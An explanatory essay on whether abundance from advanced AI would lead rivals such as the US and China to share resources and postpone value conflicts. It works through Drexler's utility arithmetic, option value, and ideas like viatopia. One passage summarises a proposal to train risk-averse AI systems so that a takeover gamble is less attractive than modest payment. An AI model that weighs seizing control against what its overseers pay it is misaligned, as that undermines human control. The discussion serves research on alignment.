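# Abundance from advanced AI as a reason for rivals to postpone value conflicts

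## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Two rivals may disagree about how the world should go while both expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to multiply the resources available to everyone. Each can try to take control before the other does, or they can agree on how to divide the future resources and leave their deepest disagreement open. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for such an agreement in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that if the total is about to become vastly larger, a reasonable share is worth nearly as much to each side as the whole, and trying to grab the whole could lose everything. Agreeing on a division makes it possible to reach what Drexler calls "paretotopia", the range of futures in which almost everyone is much better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

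Drexler's case is about sharing resources. The thought that rivals should also put off their decisions about values comes from a neighbouring line of work. Put together, the two make an argument with five premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring a very large expansion in resources, and the rivals can see it coming.
2. Resources have diminishing returns for each rival: every further unit adds less value than the one before.
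3. A fight for control puts the expansion itself at risk.
4. A division that both rivals accept as fair is available, and both will keep to it.
5. Questions of value can stay open for some time at little cost.

The conclusion is that each rival does better, by its own standards, to share the resources and postpone the conflict over values.

Premises 1 to 4 concern resources and support only the case for sharing. Premise 5 concerns values. Without it, two rivals could agree on how to divide the world's wealth and still go to war over religion. Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges this limit in a note, which says that a framework built on resources "can capture only one facet of a complex reality".

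*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys proposals for the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It lists Paretotopia and postponement separately, and a reader can accept the assumptions behind either one while rejecting those behind the other. Paretotopia comes under "abundance aligns incentives", whose assumptions are that no single actor can impose an outcome on the rest, that actors care more about what they have than about who has most, that attacking a cooperator brings no net gain, and that leaders believe forecasts of abundance enough to act on them. Postponement comes under "waypoint futures", whose main assumption is that learning more before committing is worth the delay.

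But resources and values are harder to separate than the numbering suggests. Whether returns diminish, as premise 2 claims, depends on what someone wants the resources for. A government that wants its people safe and comfortable will eventually run short of useful things to buy, while one that wants as many temples as possible can always build another. So even the half of the argument that Drexler defends rests on an assumption about what the rivals value.

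### The terms

Dividing a fixed sum of money between two heirs is zero-sum, because every pound that one gains the other loses. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off, by its own standards, and none worse off. If one farmer has too much milk and a neighbour has too much wheat, a swap is a Pareto improvement. Growth also makes room for such changes, since both heirs can gain if the estate doubles in value before they divide it. But a larger share for one heir still means a smaller share for the other, which Drexler accepts from the start.

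Paretotopia is looser than a strict Pareto improvement because of the word "almost". It also takes today as its baseline. Even if a future is far better than the present for both rivals, either might still prefer to gamble on winning everything, because an ambitious party compares its share with what it might have seized. The argument therefore needs premises 2 and 3 to show that the extra winnings are small and the gamble is dangerous.

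A value conflict is a disagreement over what is worth bringing about, rather than over who gets which resources. Suppose two countries share a river. If they quarrel over how much water each may draw, they have a resource dispute, and a cheap desalination plant could end it. If one thinks the river should run wild and the other thinks it should power a city, they have a value conflict, and more water won't resolve it.

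Diminishing returns are familiar from ordinary spending. A household might spend its first $20,000 a year on food and rent and its tenth $20,000 on a better car. A common model is logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of resources adds the same value. In Drexler's example, this makes going from $100,000 to $200,000 worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He adds that most people would care far more about the first doubling, so real returns may diminish faster than they do in this model.

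Some people have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good to them, however much they already have. Premise 2 is false for these people. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several examples, including someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000 and someone who wants to own galaxies as collector's items.

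Forethought also gives a reason to think that abundance could expose value conflicts. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but much of that agreement exists because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experience and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both favour curing malaria. Once the diseases are gone and technology can reshape a life to fit either theory, the two would build quite different lives, and each may come to see the other's as a waste. If that is right, rivals who agree on how to share resources should expect more disagreement about values afterwards, which would make it more urgent to agree to postpone those conflicts.

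### Who the rivals may be

The usual example of rivals is states, above all the United States and China, but Drexler considers a wider range of groups. He wants policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. Companies that build AI, ideologies and religions can also be rivals.

What a "share" could be depends on the kind of rival. A state has a territory and a treasury, so we can at least say what giving it half would mean. A company has owners, who may sell, and a government above it, which may take the share away. A religion or an ideology has followers spread across many countries, and often nobody with the authority to accept a division on their behalf. Premise 4 is easiest to picture for two governments negotiating. It gets harder to picture as the parties become more diffuse, and the deepest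 value conflicts are often between diffuse parties.

### Where the idea comes from

Drexler came to the idea of abundance through his work on manufacturing. His biography, *About the Author*, traces his work on molecular engineering from a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, through the doctoral research at MIT that became the book *Nanosystems*, to a technology roadmap he led for the Battelle Memorial Institute. This research aims to build things by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the goal as something like a 3D printer for almost any stable structure, one that could in principle run on cheap raw materials. The prospect of such a machine raises the question of what people would still have to fight about.

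By 2018, AI had become the more respectable route to the same prospect. Drexler gave two talks that year at EA Global in London, an effective altruism conference. In one, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he remarked that for years people could talk about advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now it was the other way around. The talk presents AI as a growing range of services, such as translation, design and planning, rather than a single machine with its own aims. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece, and progress in AI then speeds up further progress.

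In the other talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler plotted what one party has against what another has, first for a fixed total, then for a total 50% larger, and then for one a thousand times larger. On the last graph, he labelled the region where all parties see very large gains "Paretotopia". He thought no serious policy discussion could yet start from such assumptions, so he proposed working out agreements in advance that governments could use when events discredited their old plans.

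The argument does not come from the book-length report that followed, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), since none of its forty sections is about the division of resources. The report does provide the account of AI services behind premise 1. It also gives some support for premise 4 in a section on defence, where Drexler argues that very capable AI could strengthen defences enough to keep dangerous actors in check. But Drexler also warns that if progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that one group keeps to itself, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave the strongest capabilities with a single leader. This counts against the argument, because such a leader would have less reason to offer anyone a fair share.

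In August 2024 Drexler published the written version in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. It keeps the talk's logarithmic scale of value, explains it with examples in dollars, and lists other factors that help or hinder agreement, including status, power over others and security. It also states what the talk left mostly implicit, that the prospect of abundance changes incentives only if people understand it beforehand. Rivals who expect ordinary growth will behave as rivals usually do, even if abundance is coming.

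MacAskill and Moorhouse restated the idea in 2025 under the heading "radical shared abundance". In their example, the United States and China might by default sabotage each other in the hope of a greater share of the world's resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if cooperation gets the world safely to abundance, a smaller share of the enormous total could give either country more, in absolute terms, than it should expect from winning the contest.

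Drexler's version relies on premise 2, that the extra resources are real but worth little to somebody who already has plenty. The 2025 version instead compares amounts of resources, so it could persuade even a party with linear values, provided that conflict would shrink the expected total by enough. It therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, and a reader who doubts that a contest would do much damage should find it unconvincing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't assume that the new wealth would be shared, and note that it could end up in only a few hands.

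### How large the expansion could be

Drexler chose the factor of a thousand to illustrate how very large growth changes incentives. Whether growth on anything like that scale could happen depends on both how much the physical world permits and how fast people and machines could get there.

Physical limits leave enormous room for growth. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, humanity's energy production is equivalent to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and solar collectors over less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could raise energy use a hundredfold. They note that with present designs the panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated resources. But they argue that ordinary rock contains far more copper at low concentrations, and that better technology may need less of it. The hundredfold increase is therefore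 consistent with physics, but it assumes improvements in mining or in solar panels.

Space allows much more. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. If solar farms in space captured 0.1 percent of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work, they would supply 4 × 10²² watts. That is about two billion times present consumption, which agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of more than a billionfold. Forethought expects the people who decide society's direction after such a transition to be "millions or even billions of times richer" than people are now.

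A ceiling does not establish when the expansion will happen, however, and Premise 1 requires it to happen within the period rivals are now planning for. The world economy has typically grown by around 3.5 percent a year, as Drexler notes, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes about two hundred years, which is longer than any government plans for in its rivalries.

Faster technological progress alone would not raise incomes a thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. But they also estimate that technology has raised average incomes by about 1 percent a year, and a century of growth at that rate multiplies incomes by only 2.7. That would still be a very large gain for one decade.

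The rest has to come from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. Today human labour limits how quickly factories can multiply. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all of that labour, factories could build more factories, and the power plants and robots to run them. In one of their toy examples, an automated factory can copy itself in two years and three-quarters of factories work on making copies, so the stock doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in some twenty-five years. They suspect that peak growth could be much faster, and point out that fruit flies double their mass in under a week, but they do not claim to know the rate. Permits, regulation and the slow first generation of robots could hold growth back.

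As of December 2026, the evidence for rapid change is strongest in software and research. AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The thousandfold increase depends on an industrial base that reproduces itself without human labour, and such a base is still a forecast.

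## Why would a much larger total make a bigger share less worth fighting for?

Drexler models the choice facing two rivals who both know the expansion is coming. The rivals, A and B, divide a single stock of resources that starts at 1, with each holding 0.5. The stock then grows, either by half to 1.5 or a thousandfold to 1,000. A can accept an equal split of the new total or try to take 90 percent of it.

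If two rivals, A and B, each start with 0.5 and the total grows by 50 percent, an equal split gives each side 0.75. If A takes 90 percent instead, A ends with 1.35 and B with 0.15, which is 70 percent less than B had before the growth. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each side 500. If A takes 90 percent of that total, A gets 900 and B gets 100, which still leaves B 200 times as rich as it was at the start.

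In his talk, Drexler compared two ways A could be greedy if A and B start with equal shares. A could take all the gains, leaving B with what it had, or take 90 percent of the total. If the total grows by half, taking all the gains gives A two-thirds of everything, so taking 90 percent is greedier. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking all the gains gives A 99.95 percent, so taking 90 percent looks generous by comparison.

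This explains why B could live with an unequal outcome, but not why A should hold back. In raw amounts, A has far more to gain from greed than before, 400 extra units rather than 0.6. Drexler answers this by measuring value as the logarithm of what each party holds. In the smaller expansion, an equal split takes A from 0.5 to 0.75 and adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, while a successful grab takes A to 1.35 and adds ln 2.7, or about 0.99. After a thousandfold expansion, the equal split adds ln 1,000, about 6.91, and the grab adds ln 1,800, about 7.50. An equal split then gives A 92 percent of the gain from a successful grab, compared with 41 percent in the smaller expansion.

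### What chance of winning would justify a grab

Drexler argues that greed provokes opposition and that the risk outweighs the small extra gain, but he puts no number on the risk. The break-even probability supplies one. It is the chance of winning, p, at which trying for 90 percent is exactly as good to A as accepting half:

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) = value of the equal share

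Solving for p gives

p = (value of equal share − value of failing) ÷ (value of winning − value of failing)

The result depends on what happens if an attempt fails. Suppose failure wrecks the whole expansion and leaves each side with the 0.5 it began with. If the total would otherwise have grown by a factor of G, the formula becomes ln G ÷ ln(1.8 G). This gives about 41 percent for growth of 50 percent (G = 1.5) and about 92 percent for thousandfold growth (G = 1,000).

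Two evenly matched rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning. That is high enough for both to gamble in the smaller expansion, but far too low in the larger one, where a rival would need a 92 percent chance. At most one of them could really have a chance that high, although both might believe they do.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest share that an evenly matched rival should accept instead of fighting. When the total grows by half, the gamble is worth as much to each side as a certain 55 percent of the total, so no division can satisfy both. When the total grows a thousandfold, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain 2 percent. That leaves about 96 percent to bargain over, and both sides prefer any outcome of the bargaining to a fight. Drexler expects a large expansion to make competing ideas of fairness matter less, and under these assumptions the effect is large.

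The starting positions also matter far less. Suppose A begins with 0.8 of the original stock. If the total grows by half, A has no reason to accept an equal split, since half of the new total is only 0.75. If the total grows a thousandfold, half of it is 625 times A's original holding, and A's break-even probability is again about 92 percent.

### How much depends on the curve

Value can level off in ways other than a logarithm, so the table gives the break-even probability for four curves. In the first two columns of figures, a failed grab returns both sides to 0.5. In the last column, it destroys nothing and leaves the loser with 10 percent of the new total.

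| How value rises with resources | Total grows by 50%, failure wrecks the growth | Total grows 1,000-fold, failure wrecks the growth | Any growth, failure destroys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| Square root | 35% | 74% | 62% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 53% | above 99.9% | 90% |

With a linear curve, every unit is worth the same, so 900 units are nearly twice as good as 500. With a square-root curve, a party needs four times the resources to double their value. With a logarithmic curve, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value.

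Economists use relative risk aversion to measure how sharply such a curve bends. It is 0 for the linear curve, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. At 2, value has a ceiling, and each doubling of resources halves the remaining distance to it. A party that gets a thousand times its original holding has closed 99.9 percent of the gap, so seizing more can add almost no value. Such a party should gamble only if its chance of failure is below about one in two thousand, whereas a party with logarithmic values would accept a chance of up to 8 percent.

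Growth beyond a thousandfold barely raises the break-even probability for the first two curves. It never exceeds five-ninths for linear values or about 75 percent for the square root. A party with linear values may still have reasons to trade, but abundance alone won't dissuade it from fighting. With the logarithm, the break-even probability keeps rising very slowly, reaching 97 percent at a billionfold expansion.

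The economist Charles Jones (2023) found in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the shape of the curve also matters when a society decides how long to run an AI that might kill everyone. The AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of human extinction. With logarithmic values, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. The second choice is more cautious because, at that level of risk aversion, even infinite consumption would have only finite value.

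The result also depends on how dangerous the AI is. If the annual risk is 2 percent rather than 1, Jones's society shuts the AI down immediately, even with logarithmic values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) confirms the importance of the curve in a model where the risk of extinction builds up as consumption grows. A planner with a relative risk aversion above 1 tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and more still when growth is faster.

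Estimates of risk aversion indicate which curve people have. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people's consumption moves with the returns on their savings. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which pushes the published estimates up. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US government guidelines for weighing costs and benefits use 1.4. At that value, the break-even probability for the thousandfold case would be about 99 percent.

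These numbers support Drexler's choice of the logarithm, which may even understate the case for restraint. But the studies cover ordinary changes in consumption, and nobody has observed a household or a government choosing between 1,000 and 1,800 times its present wealth. The utility curve may also be much straighter for a ruler who spends resources on armies or monuments than for a family that spends them on food and housing.

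### What the fight would destroy

In the logarithmic model, the extra value of a bigger share stays the same in absolute terms as the total grows. Moving from half of the total to 90 percent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8, which adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. Drexler says the difference becomes "relatively small" as the total grows, and it does shrink relative to the whole gain.

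The break-even probability rises only because A has more to lose. When the total grows by half, a failed grab drops A from 0.75 back to 0.5, a loss of 0.41 on the logarithmic scale. When the total grows a thousandfold, failure drops A from 500 back to 0.5, a loss of 6.91, which is nearly twelve times what A could gain by winning.

If a failed attempt destroys nothing and leaves the loser with 10 percent, winning still adds ln 1.8, and losing subtracts ln 5, or about 1.61. The break-even probability is ln 5 ÷ ln 9, about 73 percent, whatever the size of the total. The size of the total doesn't affect the break-even probability for the other three curves in the table either, because the expansion multiplies every outcome by the same factor. A rival that expects to fight quickly and without destruction therefore has no more reason to hold back when the total is a thousand times larger than it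 has today.

The rise from 41 to 92 percent somewhat overstates the effect of abundance, because losing the smaller contest carries only a mild penalty. The loser falls back to 0.5, which is much better than being left with 0.15. The same formula, applied to one year of ordinary growth at 3.5 percent, gives a break-even probability of only about 6 percent, which would make war attractive to almost everybody. Real wars cost far more than a year's growth. If the loser of the smaller contest instead keeps 10 percent, or 0.15, the rise is from 73 to 92 percent, which is still large because it cuts the acceptable chance of failure from 27 percent to 8.

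Most real contests would fall between total ruin and no damage. Suppose a failed grab for the thousandfold total has a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the expansion and otherwise leaves the loser with 10 percent. The break-even probability is then about 78 percent, and it rises to about 88 percent if the chance of wrecking the expansion is one in two.

Winning could also destroy part of the total. If it destroys more than four-ninths, 90 percent of what remains is less than half of the original total. A grab then makes no sense under any of the four curves, including the linear one, even for a party that is certain to win.

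In the section on abundance in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that decision-makers who knew what was coming might care much more about growing the pie and "much less about trying to secure a marginally bigger slice". Their example of the United States and China works only if a contest between the two would put abundance at risk.

Suppose the stronger country would get 40 percent of the total by cooperating, and an average of 55 percent from a contest that left the expansion intact. If it values resources linearly, it should cooperate only when the contest would reduce the chance of reaching abundance by more than about 27 percent, for example from 90 percent to below 65. This threshold is practically the same for a hundredfold and a millionfold expansion, so the country's decision depends on how dangerous it thinks the contest would be.

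A contest fought with nuclear weapons, or worse ones, could also kill the people who started it. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If we use that figure in the two-party model, with logarithmic values and death as the result of failure, the break-even probability is about 91 percent before any expansion and 96 percent after a thousandfold one. Most of the restraint in this case comes from the fear of death, which is already present today. With a relative risk aversion of 2, abundance has a larger effect, reducing the acceptable risk of death from about 7 percent to less than one in ten thousand.

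Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives. People may reasonably risk death to live much longer, because the benefit of extra years doesn't level off as the benefit of extra consumption does. Between rivals, however, longer lives seem to favour sharing. Drexler points out that information goods are non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. The knowledge behind a cure for ageing is such a good, so a party that accepts a fair share can have the cure without fighting for it, provided each side lets the other use what it discovers.

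### Where the parties stand when they decide

Abundance could restrain the rivals even if a fight would destroy nothing. Most people would care more about doubling $100,000 than about doubling $100 million because they judge both sums from their current situation. Drexler concludes that how much people value an outcome depends on their situation when they judge it, and that no single curve will describe their preferences across such a range of sums.

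The break-even probability rises only if value levels off at an amount that today's circumstances determine. If the outcomes merely look more alike from a distance, and A therefore cares half as much about every difference between 100, 500 and 900 units, the possible gain and the possible loss both halve, and the break-even probability stays at 73 percent. Distance could still matter indirectly, because any fixed harm from fighting, such as soldiers' deaths, would weigh more against the smaller stakes.

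Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a curve of this type for a different purpose. It proposes training AI systems to prefer modest, reliable payments to a gamble on taking over the world. The curve has a ceiling, and each extra dollar closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to it. An AI with linear values and an even chance of taking over would need more than half the universe as payment for cooperating. With the recommended curve, about $394 would be enough, even if the AI thought people were only 51 percent likely to pay.

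We can give A a curve of the same shape, set so that each additional amount equal to A's present holding closes about 63 percent of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Even if a failed grab destroys nothing, the break-even probability is 69 percent with no growth, 77 percent when the total grows by half, and above 99.9 percent when it grows tenfold. If the total grew a thousandfold, even the loser of a contest over it would have practically everything it wanted. This is an extreme form of what Drexler calls satiation of demand.

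The effect depends on A making one decision about the whole expansion. Drexler stresses that the rivals must face "in effect a single-step decision", which is different from a series of small ones. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. Suppose A has logarithmic values, looks only one doubling ahead, and believes it would lose only that doubling if a grab failed. Its break-even probability is then about 54 percent at every step, compared with 92 percent if it considers the whole expansion together. Growth that looks explosive in hindsight could reach governments one budget year at a time, with a new dispute over shares each year.

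The incentive to fight may return once the rivals are rich. Suppose they have divided the thousandfold total equally and growth has stopped. Each holds 500, and one considers taking 90 percent from the other. If its appetite still levels off at the old amount, it has no reason to try. If its appetite has grown along with its wealth, the break-even probability for a contest that destroys nothing returns to its pre-expansion level of 69 percent. Forethought calls its curve "a bad model of human preferences" because people become more willing to gamble a given sum as they get richer.

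The evidence on whether people's wants keep growing is mixed. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Fewer than a quarter chose the largest option, $100 billion, and most chose $10 million or less, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article for CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. But they were imagining wealth they didn't have. Some economists objected that new wants replace old ones as incomes rise, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that this work relied on highly selective parts of the data.

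Surveys of millionaires suggest that each extra dollar adds less happiness, but that rich people still aren't content with what they have. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, studied two groups of about 2,000 millionaires each. In one group, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across wealth bands from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. The other group estimated how much more wealth would make them one point happier on a ten-point scale, and Donnelly told the news site PsyPost that they predicted "a very large amount". That answer is consistent with steeply diminishing returns, but it also means that many people with a few million dollars can still think of a use for a great deal more.

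MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about the effects of wealth. They argue that people care more about avoiding catastrophic losses as they get richer, and they cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely. Risk aversion alone doesn't imply all of this. Someone with constant relative risk aversion treats a given percentage gain or loss the same way at every level of wealth, so getting richer won't make them more careful about risking a fraction of it. But they will pay more to avoid dying, as Jones's model also implies. If a war between rich rivals could still kill them, the break-even probability with logarithmic values remains at about 96 percent after the growth has ended. If the war could return them to their original 0.5, it remains at 92 percent. If the contest is safe for the winner and leaves the loser alive with a tenth of the total, it falls back to 73 percent.

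## Why postpone value conflicts instead of settling them now?

Suppose two rivals, one devoutly religious and one secular, have agreed to divide the future's resources equally. Each could set up AI systems to run its half according to its current beliefs, with instructions that can never be changed. This wouldn't break the agreement, which covers only who gets what. The argument for sharing resources is therefore not enough to justify leaving the deepest questions open.

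The rivals have three options. Each can try to seize control. They can agree on a permanent division and decide now how each part will serve its owner's values. Or they can agree on a provisional division, use what they need in the meantime, and make the permanent decisions later. A provisional division is better than a permanent one if the rivals might learn something that changes their minds. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more "option value".

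### The value of being able to change one's mind

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for the development of wild land. A government can put off damming a valley for a year, but it can't get the wild valley back once it has built the dam. If it will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. So the government should sometimes wait even when the dam looks like the better choice today, and even if it doesn't mind risk.

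A rival deciding what to do with its half of the future is in a similar position. Suppose A favours one plan but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it would learn from a generation of study and argument that a different plan was right. If the right plan scores 100 and the wrong one scores 0, meaning no better than today's world, A can expect 70 by committing now. If A waits a generation and then chooses, it gets 100 whichever plan turns out to be right, so the option to wait is worth 30. If B has similar doubts about its own plan, B also gains 30 by waiting, even though the two plans have nothing in common.

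A gains from waiting only if it learns something and then acts on it. If a generation of study would reveal a mistake only half the time, the option to wait is worth 15. If A would ignore whatever it learned, the option is worth nothing.

The same scale can be used to value an attempt to seize control. With logarithmic values and a thousandfold expansion, winning 90 percent of the total is worth about 108.5 to A if A uses it on the right plan, and a failed attempt that wrecks the expansion is worth 0. The table shows what A can expect if it has an even chance of winning and loses nothing by waiting.

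| | A commits to its present plan | A learns first, then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to seize control | 38 | 54 |
| A accepts an equal division | 70 | 100 |

Waiting helps A in both rows, because A could also take time to think after winning. The option value of waiting is therefore not a reason to avoid seizing control, and the case against seizing it still depends on calculating what A would gain or lose by sharing.

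But the kind of agreement on offer affects how tempting a grab is. Suppose an agreement would permanently fix A's plan today, while winning would let A keep its options open. A 65 percent chance of winning is then enough to justify the attempt. If the agreement also lets A keep its options open, A needs a 92 percent chance. A treaty that forces both sides to settle their values immediately could therefore make war more attractive to a side that has doubts.

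### What waiting would cost

Leaving the universe unused would lose an enormous number of potential lives in absolute terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ people at once. Every century of delay would then lose roughly that many potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological people around each star and no simulated ones, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

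The loss, however, is a tiny fraction of what we could eventually reach. In *Astronomical waste*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reasoned that because the universe has existed for at least ten billion years, its accessible value is very unlikely to be shrinking by more than about one part in ten billion a year.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that the expansion of space carries about three of them out of range each year. He puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion. That is twice Christiano's limit, but at either rate a delay of centuries would lose almost nothing. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion would lose about 20 percent. A, who stood to gain 30 percent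 by learning first, could wait more than a billion years before the loss of galaxies cancelled that gain.

Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Reducing the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to getting values right. A century spent thinking would be worthwhile, on Ord's figures, if it improved the expected quality of the outcome by one part in 50 million.

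None of this will comfort a seventy-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people who already exist would benefit from humanity eventually settling the galaxies only if they lived long enough. Someone who cares mainly about those people therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they will die of old age first.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Bostrom's models suggest that existing people should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. But the paper leaves out the impersonal view, on which possible future lives also count, and Bostrom warns that an overall verdict would have to consider other factors.

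Jones has a second model that separates two sources of this urgency, the desire to be rich and the desire to live longer. In this model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but switching it on carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The table gives the highest risk people should accept.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
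|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

If returns to wealth diminish steeply, even infinite wealth justifies very little extra risk, but longer lives justify much more. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 5 to 29 percent if the AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These limits come from comparing using the AI now with never using it, and Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better.

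People alive now have little reason to hurry for wealth, but they may have a strong reason to hurry for medicine. Rivals can postpone a value conflict without postponing medicine. A cure for ageing doesn't commit anyone to a plan for distant galaxies, so two governments could develop it as fast as safety allows and decide about the galaxies later. A seventy-year-old hoping for the cure would have grounds to object only if the agreement slowed the research itself, for example by holding back all advanced AI until the value conflict was settled.

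A more serious drawback is that the agreement might collapse while the rivals are still thinking. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes a related point about leaving the decision to settle space to our successors. Doing so has option value if they have more moral and factual insight than we do. But much of the expected harm in the future comes from cases where indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and the option is worth little in those cases because they would make worse decisions than we would.

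We can add this danger to A's example by assuming that the agreement has the same chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse leaves A with a score of 0. If learning takes a century, waiting beats a permanent settlement only if the chance of collapse is below about 0.36 percent a year. If learning takes twenty years, the limit is about 1.8 percent a year. Both figures favor the permanent settlement by assuming that it would never collapse. The rivals should therefore decide how long to wait based on politics, and can almost ignore astronomy. A party that expects to grow weaker may want to settle everything now, even if it could learn a lot by waiting.

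### What an agreement to postpone could contain

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a kind of society that rivals might aim for in the meantime. A viatopia is an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares a society in this state to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. One form of viatopia would be the long reflection, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good life is.

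MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Rivals with opposed values could want all of these, since they are useful for almost any later plan. The list also includes ways of making collective decisions that let better arguments win over time, which rivals could find harder to agree on. For example, a church that believes truth comes from revelation would be promising to respect a method it rejects. MacAskill also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Even keeping other things open therefore requires some lock-in, and the rivals could fight over what to lock in.

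*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The hard part of writing one is deciding how it should end. If a treaty expires on a set date, both sides will spend its last years preparing for what follows. If it continues until both agree to change it, whichever side prefers the existing terms can make them permanent by refusing to negotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 takes the second approach. It has no end date, neither recognises nor rejects its members' territorial claims, and has left those claims unsettled.

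A ban on settling other star systems before 2100 would be a temporary commitment covering most of the resources at stake. On Ord's figures, the delay would forfeit about one part in 70 million of the reachable galaxies. It would hardly restrict anyone's living standards, since the Sun alone could supply billions of times the power that humanity uses now.

It makes sense to postpone settlement beyond the Solar System because it is so hard to undo. An order to turn back would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Ord points out that explorers who travel more than roughly 8 billion light years, halfway to the edge of the region we can affect, could never return or even get a message home, so no later agreement could bind them. But if no rules replace the ban when it ends, each side will want a fleet ready to launch on 1 January 2100.

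Christiano has proposed a looser arrangement that separates deliberation from competition. Rivals who stopped competing while they worked out what they want would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since growth could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggests they might instead let trustworthy AI systems earn money for them and protect them. Meanwhile, the people would think and argue at their own pace, then tell the AI systems what to do with the accumulated resources. This works only if the AI systems do what their owners want. Otherwise, the values that are easiest to build into a competitive machine will determine the future.

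Even trustworthy AI would not completely separate deliberation from competition. People learn from talking to opponents, but opponents can also use the conversation to manipulate them. Christiano considers letting the two sides deliberate apart for a long time, but notes that one of them might come back hostile. Competition also corrects some mistakes, because groups with badly distorted beliefs tend to lose influence. Guaranteeing every group its share, however badly it reasons, would remove that check.

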